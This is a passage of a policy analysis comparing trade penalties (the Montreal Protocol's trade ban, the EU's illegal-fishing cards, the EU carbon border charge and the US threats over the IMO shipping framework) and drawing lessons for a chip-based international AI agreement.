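The example of six invented states from the opening section shows how the number of members matters. As before, each state loses a net 10 by joining. Suppose that a non-member loses 4 for every member that refuses to trade with it, and a member loses 1 for every non-member it refuses to trade with.

| Other states already inside | Loss from staying out | Cost of joining | Choice |
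|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | stays out |
| 2 | 8 | 13 | stays out |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | indifferent |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | joins |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | joins |

With four members the other two will join, but with two members nobody else will, and those two would rather leave. So the ban can bring in the remaining countries once enough have joined, but it can't get an agreement started. The Protocol's drafters dealt with this by making the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The threat is also credible on these numbers, because when one state is outside, refusing to trade with it leaves each member 1 worse off, while its joining would make each 3 better off.

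All countries in Barrett's model are alike, so it has no fund and no equivalent of China, which could supply itself. Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied an embargo on free riders with two groups of countries that differ in how much fuel they use and how much climate damage they suffer. Depending on the values assumed, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases it would have held a global agreement together, but the threat was not credible because members would not have wanted to carry it out. Payments among the members could sometimes make it credible. The ozone fund instead paid the targets of the trade ban to join, but the two cases suggest that a trade penalty may need to be combined with payments when countries differ a lot.

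Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models the Montreal Protocol as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to take part, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. One country's accession can lead others to join sooner, by making membership more attractive, or to wait, by making free-riding more attractive. Wagner uses the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol to estimate which effect dominated and how strongly. He then runs counterfactual experiments on the model to explore which mechanisms could explain the pattern. He applies the same method to European trade agreements and Germany's investment treaties.

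This design can show whether governments responded to one another's decisions, but it is less able to show whether they responded to the ban. A trade ban would make countries more likely to join as others did, but so could ordinary diplomatic pressure or substitutes that became cheaper as more countries bought them. Each country provides only one ratification date, and the ban threatened all outsiders on the same timetable, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Evidence of the ban's effect has to come from differences in exposure, such as those between an exporter like Korea and a country with a large home market like India, but those countries also differed in other ways.

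*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements, not only those on ozone. It finds that agreements with provisions restricting economic activity tend to be amended more, and argues that trade provisions can lead companies in non-member states to press their governments to join. Korea's electronics exporters had such a reason to want their government in the Montreal Protocol. The link with amendments is a correlation, though, and governments may put strict trade clauses into agreements they already expect to grow.

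### Why the threat cost members so little

When China, India and Korea were deciding whether to join, the only trade ban in force was on importing the main CFCs and halons from non-members. The ban on exporting these chemicals to non-members took effect in January 1993, and the ban on importing products containing them by that May. All three countries had joined before either ban took effect, so members never had to stop selling the chemicals to India or refuse Korean air conditioners.

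Members would also have lost little by carrying out the threat, because they were giving up the same chemicals themselves. A member that stopped trading CFCs with outsiders would have lost a supply it had promised to stop using and customers for a product it would soon stop making. In 1987 American companies sold a little over $500 million worth of CFCs, compared with $28 billion for the goods and services that depended on them, so a ban on the chemicals alone would have affected a small fraction of that trade.

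CFC producers mostly wanted the rules to cover everyone. American companies expected strict laws at home and didn't want foreign competitors to escape them, so DuPont and the industry's main lobby group supported international controls during the negotiations. Companies that had invested in substitutes also gained from any rule that kept cheap CFCs off the market. Nordhaus's proposal relied on tariff income to make members willing to penalise outsiders, whereas the ozone treaty's members had domestic industries that stood to profit from the penalties.

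By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside the treaty. They had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer of ozone-depleting substances. No government had brought a trade dispute over the ban. Very few companies had moved production abroad to escape the treaty, though wide membership explains this as much as the ban does, since there were few places left to move to.

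Members were more reluctant to use trade bans against one another. In 1997 they agreed to set up licensing systems to reduce smuggling, but rejected a proposal to stop trading in the chemicals with any member that failed to do so. Smugglers were then moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year, much of it hidden among shipments that the treaty still allowed to developing countries.

### How AI chips compare with CFCs

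A ban on supplying AI chips to non-members would have one advantage over the ozone ban, because advanced chips are harder to replace than CFCs. India and China could make CFCs in ordinary chemical plants. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. Few countries could replace the chips or the machines quickly, so alternative supply would at first cancel a much smaller share of the penalty. That share would grow if China's efforts to build its own chips succeed.

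A treaty can define chips, as it could CFCs, but less easily. It can list a CFC by name, and the chemical never changes, whereas a list of chips would have to set performance limits, and companies can design products that fall just below them. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the deadlines for listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, which binds all members six months later, including those who voted against. Adding a chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement would need to update its list of chips by a binding vote, or members could spend years disagreeing about which chips the ban covered.

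The lack of a substitute is a much bigger problem. Countries that gave up CFCs still had refrigerators, because other chemicals could do the same job. A government that accepts a cap on training gives up the more capable model it could have built, and no other product can replace it. That makes compensation expensive. The Montreal Protocol's members could bring in China and India with a supplement of $80 million because the fund only had to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. A leading AI power would want payment for lost economic and military advantages.

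Chipmakers have less to gain from a trade ban than CFC producers did. DuPont could hope to sell new chemicals to its old customers, but a chipmaker that stops selling to a non-member has no replacement to offer and loses the business. AI developers are in a position closer to that of the American CFC companies, as OpenAI's call for common standards suggests.

Members of an AI agreement would also go on using the chips they withheld. Nobody could suspect members of the ozone treaty of keeping CFCs for themselves, at least in the long run. A state denied chips by countries that are buying them in enormous numbers has good reason to think the aim is to slow it down. An exemption like paragraph 8, which would lift the ban on any state that followed the rules, would address part of this suspicion. But compliance with the ozone treaty was measured by reported tonnages of production, imports and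 exports. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might have to check what a rival government's data centres are doing, which that government would be much less willing to allow.

Governments agreed more about the harm from CFCs than they now do about the harm from AI, though less than hindsight suggests. DeSombre points out that when they signed the treaty in 1987, chemists had shown in the laboratory that CFCs could destroy ozone, but nobody had yet observed any resulting environmental damage. British scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, which alarmed the public. Expeditions in the late 1980s found more ozone loss than models had predicted, and the treaty's expert panels brought such findings to each round of negotiations. A tonne of CFCs did the same damage wherever a country released it, so governments could negotiate over a common quantity.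 Trump and Xi, by contrast, have endorsed "minimum guardrails" for AI without defining them.

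## The European Union's yellow and red cards for illegal fishing

The European Union refuses fish from countries that fail to police their fishing fleets. It does this alone, without a club for those countries to join. The EU is the world's largest importer of fish, with 34 percent of the trade by value, according to *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (2022), a report by the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU policies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first gives a government a formal warning, known as a yellow card. If the government doesn't reform, it can receive a red card, which means an import ban. By 2022 the Commission had warned 27 countries, lifted 14 warnings after reforms and issued six red cards.

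Illegal fishing includes fishing without a licence, hiding catches from the authorities and breaking the rules that protect fish stocks. It is a form of free-riding, because a fleet that ignores catch limits takes fish that other fleets have left in the sea. One estimate put the illegal catch at 10 to 26 million tonnes a year in the early 2000s, worth $10 billion to $23 billion.

### How the system works

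The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008* (2008), which took effect in January 2010. Every shipment of wild-caught sea fish imported into the EU must have a catch certificate validated by the flag state, the country where the fishing vessel is registered. As with embodied carbon, customs officers can't get the information they need by inspecting the product. A tuna fillet looks the same whether or not the boat had a licence, so they have to rely on the paperwork.

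EU countries check that paperwork unevenly. In 2019 they received about 285,000 certificates, checked around 64 percent and rejected 29 shipments. Spain checked every certificate and sent doubtful ones to specialist investigators, while Sweden didn't check certificates from one "low-risk" country that supplied more than 80 percent of Swedish imports. Importers could therefore send fish through the country with the weakest controls. Paper certificates also made forgery easier. The European Commission's *Illegal fishing* states that importers and authorities have had to use a common electronic system since 10 January 2026.

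Even perfect checks at the border would be of little use if the flag state signed certificates without knowing what its boats were doing. The cards deal with that problem by penalising the country rather than the shipment. There are five steps:

1. **Dialogue.** The Commission sends the government a questionnaire, usually has a sample of its certificates analysed, and visits if the government agrees. It also offers training and advice. Most countries make the necessary changes at this point.
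2. **Yellow card.** The Commission publishes its reasons and proposes an action plan with an initial deadline of six months, which it can extend. The warning carries no sanctions.
3. **Red card.** The Commission identifies the country as non-cooperating, and EU countries must reject fish caught by its vessels. IUU Watch (2015) explains that the ban applies to fish whose certificates are validated after the decision takes effect.
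4. **Listing.** The Council, where national ministers meet, puts the country on a public list. EU vessels must then stop fishing in its waters, and the EU ends any fisheries partnership with it.
5. **Delisting.** The Commission can propose removing the country once it has corrected the main faults and shown that it will keep up the effort.

The WTO's *European Union #228 (v.7)* (2025), the EU's notice of the ban to other governments, lists five countries: Cambodia, Cameroon, Comoros, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago. It gives conservation and the protection of animals as reasons but cites no specific clause of trade law. The best-known test of such a defence is US–Shrimp, a dispute over American import bans meant to protect sea turtles. Countries under a yellow card in the second half of 2026 included Vietnam, Ghana and Panama.

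### Thailand, Sri Lanka and others that reformed

Thailand processes a large share of the world's tuna and has a big fishing fleet. In 2011 the Commission found weaknesses in its laws, its fleet controls and its validation of catch certificates. After four years of cooperation brought little progress, the Commission issued a yellow card in 2015. Thailand then passed new fisheries laws, introduced criminal penalties for the worst offences, set up a new control system and improved how it traced fish through ports and factories. The Commission lifted the card in 2019.

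The Commission had offered help before and after 2015, so the formal threat to Thai exports is a plausible reason for the change. But Thailand also faced other new pressures. The army had taken power in 2014, and reports of forced labour on Thai boats were worrying foreign buyers.

South Korea moved faster. The Commission lifted its warning in April 2015, less than two years after issuing it, once the government had revised the law on its long-distance fleet, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Analysis Highlights Common Failures in Fight Against Illegal Fishing* (2016). Taiwan took three and a half years. Both had large fleets to regulate, but their governments could enforce new rules once they had passed them.

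Sri Lanka reformed only after receiving a red card. The Commission had warned it at the same time as Belize, Fiji, Panama, Togo and Vanuatu. In October 2014, after four years of talks, the Commission proposed a ban on Sri Lankan fish. It confirmed on the same day that the other five had dealt with their problems, according to a Commission briefing carried by the news site EUbusiness. Belize had also needed a ban, which the EU imposed in March 2014. *Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing* (Popescu and Chahri, 2017) puts the time between red card and delisting at 13 months for Belize, 20 for Sri Lanka and 35 for Guinea, the first three countries to leave the list.

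### Vietnam, Panama and others still under a card

Vietnam has been under a yellow card since 2017, although it exports a lot of fish to the EU and has worked hard to have the card lifted. By the end of September 2026 it had registered all 80,003 of its fishing boats that are at least six metres long and fitted tracking devices to 27,238 of the 27,520 that are at least 15 metres long. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam intensifies efforts to combat illegal fishing* reports that, after a fifth inspection, the government had met 31 of the Commission's 38 recommendations, was working on five and was discussing the other two. The government hoped to have the card lifted by the end of the year, and its campaign was still under way in November, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Pêche : intensifier les efforts pour faire retirer le “carton jaune”* (2026).

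Some of the remaining work is harder than passing a law. The government wants no Vietnamese boat to be caught fishing illegally in foreign waters, which depends on the skippers of thousands of small boats. Local authorities also bear some of the cost. VietnamPlus' *Dong Thap tightens fishing vessel management to combat IUU fishing* reports that the province has set aside $1.16 million, mostly to scrap boats that no longer fish.

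The Commission cleared Panama in 2014 and warned it again in December 2019, after finding that its efforts had slackened. Nearly seven years later, the government put its own compliance at 75 percent (Rodríguez 2026, *Gobierno de Panamá cifra en 75% el cumplimiento*). Earlier in 2026, the head of the fisheries authority told Panama's *La Prensa* that the required legal changes were complete and that every vessel in the international fleet carried an observer. The main task left was a system for tracing fish from catch to export.

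One reason for the slow progress may be that Panama has other customers. La Prensa's *Unión Europea auditará a Panamá este año* reports that only 8 percent of Panama's fish production went to Europe in 2025 and that its main markets are the United States and Taiwan. If the same share applies to its $275 million of fish exports, a ban would put about $22 million a year at risk, although it would also cover tuna that foreign-owned boats catch under the Panamanian flag. The government still wants the card lifted. The foreign minister chaired the November meeting that reviewed the reforms, according to the Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores' *Comisión interinstitucional revisa avances para salir de la tarjeta amarilla* (2026).

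Ghana also received a second warning, in 2021, after the Commission had lifted its first. Its fishing industry still did not know in July 2026 when the card would be lifted, according to Business & Financial Times' *Fisheries sector fears protracted validity of EU yellow card* (2026). Both second warnings show that a government can relax once the threat has passed, so a penalty tied to conduct requires continued monitoring.

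Cambodia has been on the red-card list since the first version in March 2014, and Comoros since 2017. The EU traded little or no fish with 14 of the 27 countries it had warned by 2022. Some of those countries had never named an authority to validate catch certificates, so they couldn't have sold fish to the EU even without a warning.

The Commission says it warns such countries because many of them offer flags of convenience, registering foreign-owned boats for a fee without supervising them. Comoros had left its register to agents around the world and didn't know where its boats were or what they caught. A ban makes its flag less attractive, so it may lose registration fees. But the owners can register their boats in another country and keep selling to the EU, since no international rule stops them.

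### How much the cards changed

The auditors concluded that the cards had led to reforms in most of the countries concerned. Their evidence was new laws, controls and penalties, not a measured fall in illegal catches. Governments missed the United Nations target of ending illegal fishing by 2020. The catch certificate also shows only that the fish was caught legally, so if a coastal country sets no limit on overfishing, fish caught there in huge quantities can still qualify.

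The effect on trade is even harder to trace. A red-carded country's boats can sell elsewhere, and some of their catch may reach the EU through a third country, a route the auditors' trade figures don't capture. Panama's sales show that other buyers exist, but not how much fish a ban would divert to them.

Some warned countries also joined the Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty that requires governments to keep boats involved in illegal fishing out of their ports. Thailand joined in 2016, a year after its warning, and Vietnam in 2019. Many countries that had received no warning joined in those years too, because the treaty took effect in 2016, so the dates alone don't prove that the cards led Thailand and Vietnam to join. Sri Lanka had joined in 2011, before its warning, but the EU still banned its fish four years later because it had failed to control its boats.

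A more serious criticism is that the cards fall on smaller countries. The 25 countries that Popescu and Chahri counted were in Asia, the Pacific, the Caribbean, West Africa and the western Indian Ocean. The seven in Asia were Cambodia, the Philippines, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. China and Russia were not on the list, and neither is among the five countries under a red card. Yet they rank as the two riskiest countries for illegal fishing in an index cited by LDAC and MAC (2025), two councils that advise the Commission on fisheries.

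The Commission has warned some important suppliers, including Thailand, Vietnam and Ecuador, but has never given any of the three a red card. Thailand reformed and Vietnam is trying to, so their cases don't show what the Commission would do if a large supplier refused to reform.

The EU also uses a different procedure for its own fleets. The Commission can take a member country to court but can't give it a card. CFFA (2024), a group that campaigns on European fishing in Africa, said nothing had come of its 2019 complaint about Italian boats fishing illegally off Sierra Leone. The Commission had told the group that Italy gave "convincing answers" about its controls. The auditors found that some EU countries' fines were too small to cancel the profit from illegal fishing. A government with a yellow card could fairly object to a stricter standard for outsiders.

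### What an AI agreement could borrow

The EU could act without waiting for other countries to join. In Barrett's model of the ozone treaty, a trade ban persuades outsiders only when enough members take part, but one very large buyer can be enough. The penalty has also cost the EU little, because most of the banned countries sold it almost no fish. European fishing companies benefit when competitors who break the rules lose customers, much as DuPont benefited from limits on cheap CFCs. The main exception is the companies whose boats can no longer fish in Comorian waters.

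The warning stage seems to explain much of the system's success. The EU tells a government exactly what is wrong and gives it time to act before its exporters lose money. The warning carries no formal sanction but still causes some inconvenience. Denmark, for example, inspects certificates from yellow-carded countries more closely. Financial regulators use similar warning lists and blacklists for countries with weak controls on money laundering.

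The warnings work only because bans sometimes follow. Suppose a ban would cost a country $20 million and reform would cost it $8 million. Reform has the lower expected cost if the government thinks the chance of a ban is above 40 percent. By 2022 the EU had issued red cards to six of the 27 countries it had warned, or 22 percent. But the 27 include countries that reformed in time, so the risk for a government that ignored the warning must have been higher.

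The EU lifts its penalties based on a country's conduct, not on whether it has signed a treaty. This approach would be useful for AI because a government that distrusts the members' treaty could still require safety tests and supervise large training runs, and the members could then lift the penalty. The conditions for lifting it would also have to rest on rules that the target recognises. In one EU decision, reproduced by Lexaris, the country's departures from voluntary guidelines counted only as supporting evidence for identifying it as non-cooperating.

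The drawback is that the members have to judge when the conduct is good enough, and the target may not trust their judgment. A Dutch member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to set clear criteria for lifting Panama's yellow card (Vega Loo, 2026, *Eurodiputado pide a la Unión Europea retirar la tarjeta amarilla a Panamá*). A numbered list like the 38 recommendations given to Vietnam helps, but its last items can still take years to settle.

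The EU also combined the threat with help. IUU Watch's *Third country carding* (2016) reports that more than 55 developing countries had received EU technical assistance by the end of 2015. A poorer country might likewise be unable to supervise its data centres without trained inspectors, whatever penalty it faced.

The comparison with AI weakens because the EU refuses to buy fish, while under most AI proposals members would refuse to supply an input. People fish illegally to sell the catch, so losing a large market removes part of the reason for doing it. A government that trains a dangerous model for its own army needs no foreign customers, so a ban on its AI exports would not remove its main motive. To put pressure on it, members would have to withhold something it needs, such as chips.

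A warning before a chip ban would also give the target time to stock up. A country that normally bought 100,000 chips a year could order 300,000 during a six-month warning and then go three years without buying more. A country warned about its fishing can't do the same, because it can't sell years of future catches in six months. Members could prevent stockpiling by limiting deliveries to the usual amount during the warning period, though a buyer that expected the warning would order early.

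Long warnings are also much riskier with AI. Vietnam has been under a yellow card for nine years, and some of its boats have kept fishing illegally. That harms fish stocks and other countries' fleets, but the Commission can tolerate the delay. A country that trained unsafe models for nine years while negotiating an action plan could do the damage that the agreement was meant to prevent. Members would need to set short deadlines or ask the country to stop its largest training runs as soon as they issued the warning.

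## The European Union's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon dioxide that factories abroad released in making them. It is the largest working example of a penalty on embodied content. The charge can differ from one factory to the next, whereas a red card for illegal fishing shuts out a country's whole catch. It applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026, although importers won't start paying until February 2027. A foreign government can reduce the charge without signing anything, by making its own producers pay for their emissions.

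### How the charge works

Factories in the EU must hand in a permit, called an allowance, for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. This makes production in Europe more expensive, so companies may move it to countries where emissions cost nothing. Economists call this carbon leakage. The regulation's declared aim is to prevent it, according to Article 1 as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)564* (2023). So the EU's main motive is to keep production at home. Any spread of carbon pricing to other countries is a side effect of one provision, which lets importers deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

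The charge covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Iron and steel made up 69 percent of the covered tonnage the EU imported from 2023 to 2025, according to Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (2026). Companies that import less than 50 tonnes a year of steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers combined pay nothing on them. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* (2026) reports that this should exempt about 90 percent of importers while keeping at least 99 percent of the emissions covered.

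To work out the bill, an importer starts with the emissions per tonne of product. For steel, this covers only direct emissions, not those from generating the electricity the mill uses. The importer can report the factory's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. The verifier must visit the factory in the first year and at least once every two years after that, according to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

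An importer without verified emissions data uses a default value, which is the average for that product in the exporting country plus a mark-up. The mark-up is 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028, according to *EU's CBAM just became much tougher* (Maimele, 2026). If a country has no reliable data, the Commission uses the average of the ten highest-emitting exporters. This gives clean factories a reason to report their actual emissions. But a clean factory that can't find a verifier pays as if its emissions were above average, and Maimele warns that South Africa is short of verifiers.

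The importer then subtracts an amount to match the free allowances that EU producers still receive. The EU began phasing out those allowances for the covered industries in 2026, so the charge on each imported tonne will rise even if the carbon price stays the same.

The importer must buy a certificate for each remaining tonne of emissions. The Commission sets the certificate's price at the average price in the EU's allowance auctions. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026) gives prices of €75.36, €75.28 and €82.32 for the first three quarters of 2026. Importers must hand in their certificates for 2026 by 30 September 2027.

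The EU is still changing the rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 more products, such as screws, metal furniture and washing machines, from 2028. Without the extension, a foreign company could avoid the charge on its steel by making the steel into washing machines before export. Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) reports that EU governments want about 200 products and that the European Parliament settled its position in September 2026. Negotiators scheduled their first political meeting for 20 October.

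The governments also want to stop resource shuffling, in which a company with several plants sends the output of its cleanest plant to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere. This reduces the charge without reducing emissions. Another proposed clause would let the Commission temporarily exempt a product if the charge caused severe harm by raising prices.

### The charge on one shipment of steel

EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* (2026) estimates that importers would pay €254.13 a tonne, or about 3.37 certificates, on Indian hot-rolled coil, a basic form of sheet steel. This estimate uses default emissions values and the price for the first quarter of 2026. At the third-quarter price, the charge would be about €278 a tonne. Using actual emissions data could cut the charge by up to a factor of five.

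If a hypothetical mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the adjustment for free allowances removes 1.3 tonnes of that, an importer of 1,000 tonnes of its steel needs 700 certificates. At €75 each, they cost €52,500.

The Commission settled the rules for the deduction in November 2026. According to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (2026), importers can deduct only what the producer paid after free allowances, refunds and other compensation, and an independent certifier must confirm the amount. Importers who use default emissions values must also use a default carbon price published by the Commission.

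| Carbon price where the mill operates | Mill pays at home | Importer pays the EU |
|---|---|---|
| none | €0 | €52,500 |
| €10 a tonne, with 90% of allowances free | €2,000 | €50,500 |
| €10 a tonne, with no free allowances | €20,000 | €32,500 |
| €75 a tonne, with free allowances for 1,300 tonnes | €52,500 | €0 |

The total is €52,500 in every row, so the foreign government decides how much of it to collect itself and how much to leave to the EU. A carbon price that producers mostly do not pay in practice earns almost no deduction.

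### What a foreign government gains from the deduction

The release condition is unusually clear. Every euro that a producer pays in carbon prices at home takes a euro off the charge, so no Commission official has to judge whether a government has done enough, as one must before lifting a yellow card. The condition also rewards partial effort, whereas Nordhaus's uniform tariff is the same for a country that does a little as for one that does nothing. But the deduction covers only carbon prices, so a government that cuts emissions through regulation or subsidies gets none, although its factories will owe less if they become cleaner.

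The incentive is weak for a country that sells little to Europe. To qualify, a carbon price must cover goods sold at home as well as exports. Suppose a country makes 20 million tonnes of steel a year and sells 1 million to the EU. At a charge of €52.50 a tonne, the EU would collect €52.5 million. To keep that money, the government would have to collect €1.05 billion from its steelmakers, 95 percent of it on steel that never goes to Europe. The money would stay in the country, but the steelmakers would object. This is a version of Nordhaus's criticism of carbon charges, since the penalty covers only traded goods while the obligation covers all goods.

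### Whether the charge spread carbon pricing

The European Commission counts about 80 carbon pricing instruments, covering about 28 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. The count doesn't show how many governments acted because of the border charge. Several large exporters have created or extended carbon markets since the EU proposed the charge in July 2021, but most had begun planning them before then.

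Turkey is the best evidence that the charge had an effect. It was the second-largest supplier of covered goods to the EU by weight from 2023 to 2025, after Ukraine. It passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued rules for an emissions market in August 2026. Plants that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year will have to trade allowances, and smaller ones must report their emissions. *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), by the Turkish law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, describes both the law and the market rules as a response to the EU's climate programme. But Turkey had already adopted rules on monitoring emissions in 2014, and as a candidate for EU membership it has other reasons to copy EU law. The charge therefore probably explains when Turkey acted better than it explains where the idea came from.

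China's plans for a carbon market predate the EU's charge. China opened regional trial markets in 2013, and by 2017 the government planned a national market that would eventually cover heavy industry. The national market opened for power stations in July 2021, the same month that the EU proposed its charge. In 2025 China added steel, cement and aluminium. All three are on the EU's list, so the charge may have influenced which industries China added first. But China has so far given these producers nearly all their allowances free, so under the November rules their European customers can deduct very little.

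The charge's influence on India and Brazil is harder to judge. India has run a trading scheme for energy savings in factories since 2012, and its parliament authorised a carbon market in December 2022. Brazil's 2009 climate law provided for a national carbon market, but Congress didn't create one until December 2024. In both countries the idea came before the EU's proposal and the decisive law came after it. This timing is consistent with a government that wanted the deduction, but also with one that was slowly carrying out an old plan.

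Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's low estimate of what carbon border taxes can achieve covers only the taxes' effects on trade and production. If the deduction for carbon prices paid abroad also leads foreign governments to price carbon, the true effect is larger, though a carbon market with almost free allowances would add little. Better evidence will come after 2027, when importers have paid their first bills and exporting governments can see how much revenue is going to the EU instead of to them.

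Norway and Iceland will join the charging area in January 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027* (2026), but both countries already took part in the EU's carbon market.

### Objections and concessions

Russia, the third-largest supplier of covered goods by weight, filed a complaint against the charge at the World Trade Organization in 2025. China, India, Brazil and South Africa tried to put "unilateral" climate trade measures on the agenda of the UN climate talks. They argue that rich countries, which caused most past emissions, are shifting the cost of cutting emissions to poorer ones. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, has threatened to retaliate.

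The charge affects a lot of trade for some countries. Maimele estimates that the current charge and its planned extension would together cover $5.8 billion of South Africa's exports to the EU, about 30 percent of its 2024 total. Almost all the exports added by the extension would come from the car industry.

The United States has sought concessions. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the Commission promised to work on more flexibility in applying the charge, after Washington raised concerns about small American companies. The 50-tonne exemption, which the EU adopted that October, applies to importers of goods from any country. In 2026 SteelOrbis reported that the American ambassador had accused the EU of a double standard over the charge and Section 232, the national-security law behind American tariffs on steel. An American steel exporter can't use the deduction for a national carbon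 price, because the United States doesn't have one.

### A simulated climate club and China's reaction

The EU charges importers on its own, but several rich countries could do so together as a climate club. In July 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a one-day role-playing game about such a club. CSIS's *Power and Planet* describes how 25 experts from universities, companies, embassies and trade associations formed three teams. Eleven played the "G7+", made up of most G7 countries, the EU, Australia and South Korea. Nine played emerging economies, including India, Russia and Turkey, and five played parts of the Chinese government. The game's three rounds covered 2027 to 2032. The organisers told the G7+ team to start by forming a climate club, and scored each team on its economy, emissions, domestic support and alliances.

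The G7+ players agreed that each member would have its own carbon border measure and exempt the other members. China's players called the plan vague and protectionist, but at first they only asked for details and began talks with Brazil and India on a common way to count emissions. In the second round they offered a rival scheme with shared technology and free trade in green goods. No country joined it, partly because governments didn't want to open their markets to Chinese products. China's players also won support from India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa for a trade complaint against American carbon tariffs.

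China retaliated only in the last round, by banning exports of technology for processing critical minerals. Its players had held back because they thought the Chinese economy was too weak for a long trade war. The American players would not accept China as a member of the club, so China could not end the penalty by joining.

In the game, the club recruited Mexico and Turkey, which trade heavily with its members and wanted access to its market for green goods. Both asked that products made there by Chinese companies qualify. Mexico later left because of inflation and shrinking economic opportunities. Turkey stayed after the EU offered faster accession talks and South Korea promised investment. Brazil, India and Indonesia never joined, and neither bloc courted India directly. The game ended with worse trade tensions and only slightly more ambitious climate policies.

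The game was run once, with invented incentives, and the organisers tossed a coin to decide whether the WTO's appeal court would reopen, so it can't show what Beijing would do. The play reflected how a group of specialists expected the pressure to build, with a slow start and retaliation in minerals rather than general tariffs. The G7+ team spent so much time on disputes between its American and European players that it had little left for recruiting other countries.

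### American threats and the vote on shipping emissions

The CSIS players imagined how outsiders would respond to an existing club. In 2025 the United States went further by threatening countries for supporting an agreement that governments had not yet adopted.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had drafted a Net-Zero Framework for ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce more than 85 percent of international shipping emissions. It would set gradually tightening limits on emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed them. The framework would amend Annex VI of the Marpol treaty on pollution from ships, an annex that not every IMO member has signed. In April 2025, 89 percent of the Annex VI countries that voted on the draft approved it, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*. Formal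 adoption in October needed approval from two-thirds of the Annex VI countries voting.

The United States walked out of the April talks and warned of "reciprocal measures". Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) reports that four American departments issued a joint statement against the framework in August. Just before the October meeting, the administration went further and listed the penalties it was considering for countries that supported the framework, including restrictions on visas and port access, port fees and sanctions.

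On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global. It would have failed if four supporters had voted against it. Lloyd's List reports that Russia, China and the big oil exporters supported the delay and EU countries opposed it, except for Greece and Cyprus, which abstained. According to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025), some governments that had approved the framework in April voted to delay it.

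The votes alone can't show how many governments gave way to the threats. Oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose a charge on ships' fuel, and a few governments may have wanted more time to negotiate. But approval was broad in April, the American threats then escalated, and only 49 countries voted against delay in October. The margin was so small that the threats could have changed the outcome by swaying only a few governments. They also required little of Washington, because it never had to turn away a ship.

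In March 2026, after the adjournment, the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework. The spring meeting left the framework unchanged, but National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that members could propose new amendments before the next one. Five days of talks in November failed to settle the differences, and the IMO then changed its timetable, ruling out an adoption vote before 2027, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

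The United States still opposes any compulsory carbon price and prefers voluntary incentives. Schuler's *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay* (2026) reports that a coalition of 107 shipping organisations asked governments to combine parts of the competing proposals. Shipowners fear that without a global rule they will face a patchwork of regional ones. By 3 December, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026), the likely outcome was a new round of talks in 2027, with the emission targets and the charge both open to renegotiation, and a delay in the rules taking effect from 2027 to 2029. The committee still had to approve this the next day.

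The shipping vote adds a term to the opening section's condition for joining. If a powerful outsider threatens to punish joiners, its threat adds to the cost of joining, J. Call the expected harm C, and the condition becomes

P × (1 − s) > J + C

In the invented example, with a penalty of 14, no alternative supply and a joining cost of 10, an outsider could keep the state out by threatening retaliation that would cost it more than 4. The members could respond with a larger penalty, which would leave the state facing threats from both sides. Or they could promise to compensate it for the retaliation, which would be expensive if the outsider were the United States and the agreement needed many small countries that depend on American trade.

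## United States conditions on access to advanced chips and models

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a country that wants large AI data centres usually needs Washington's permission, or at least its tolerance. Since January 2025, two administrations have tried to use that position to influence countries other than China through worldwide quotas, separate bargains with Gulf states, a voluntary declaration and, from November 2026, a licensing rule backed by a threat of import restrictions. Washington mostly wanted these countries to keep advanced computing power away from China, and sometimes to invest in the United States. It did not make access depend on limiting or testing powerful AI models.

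### The AI Diffusion Rule

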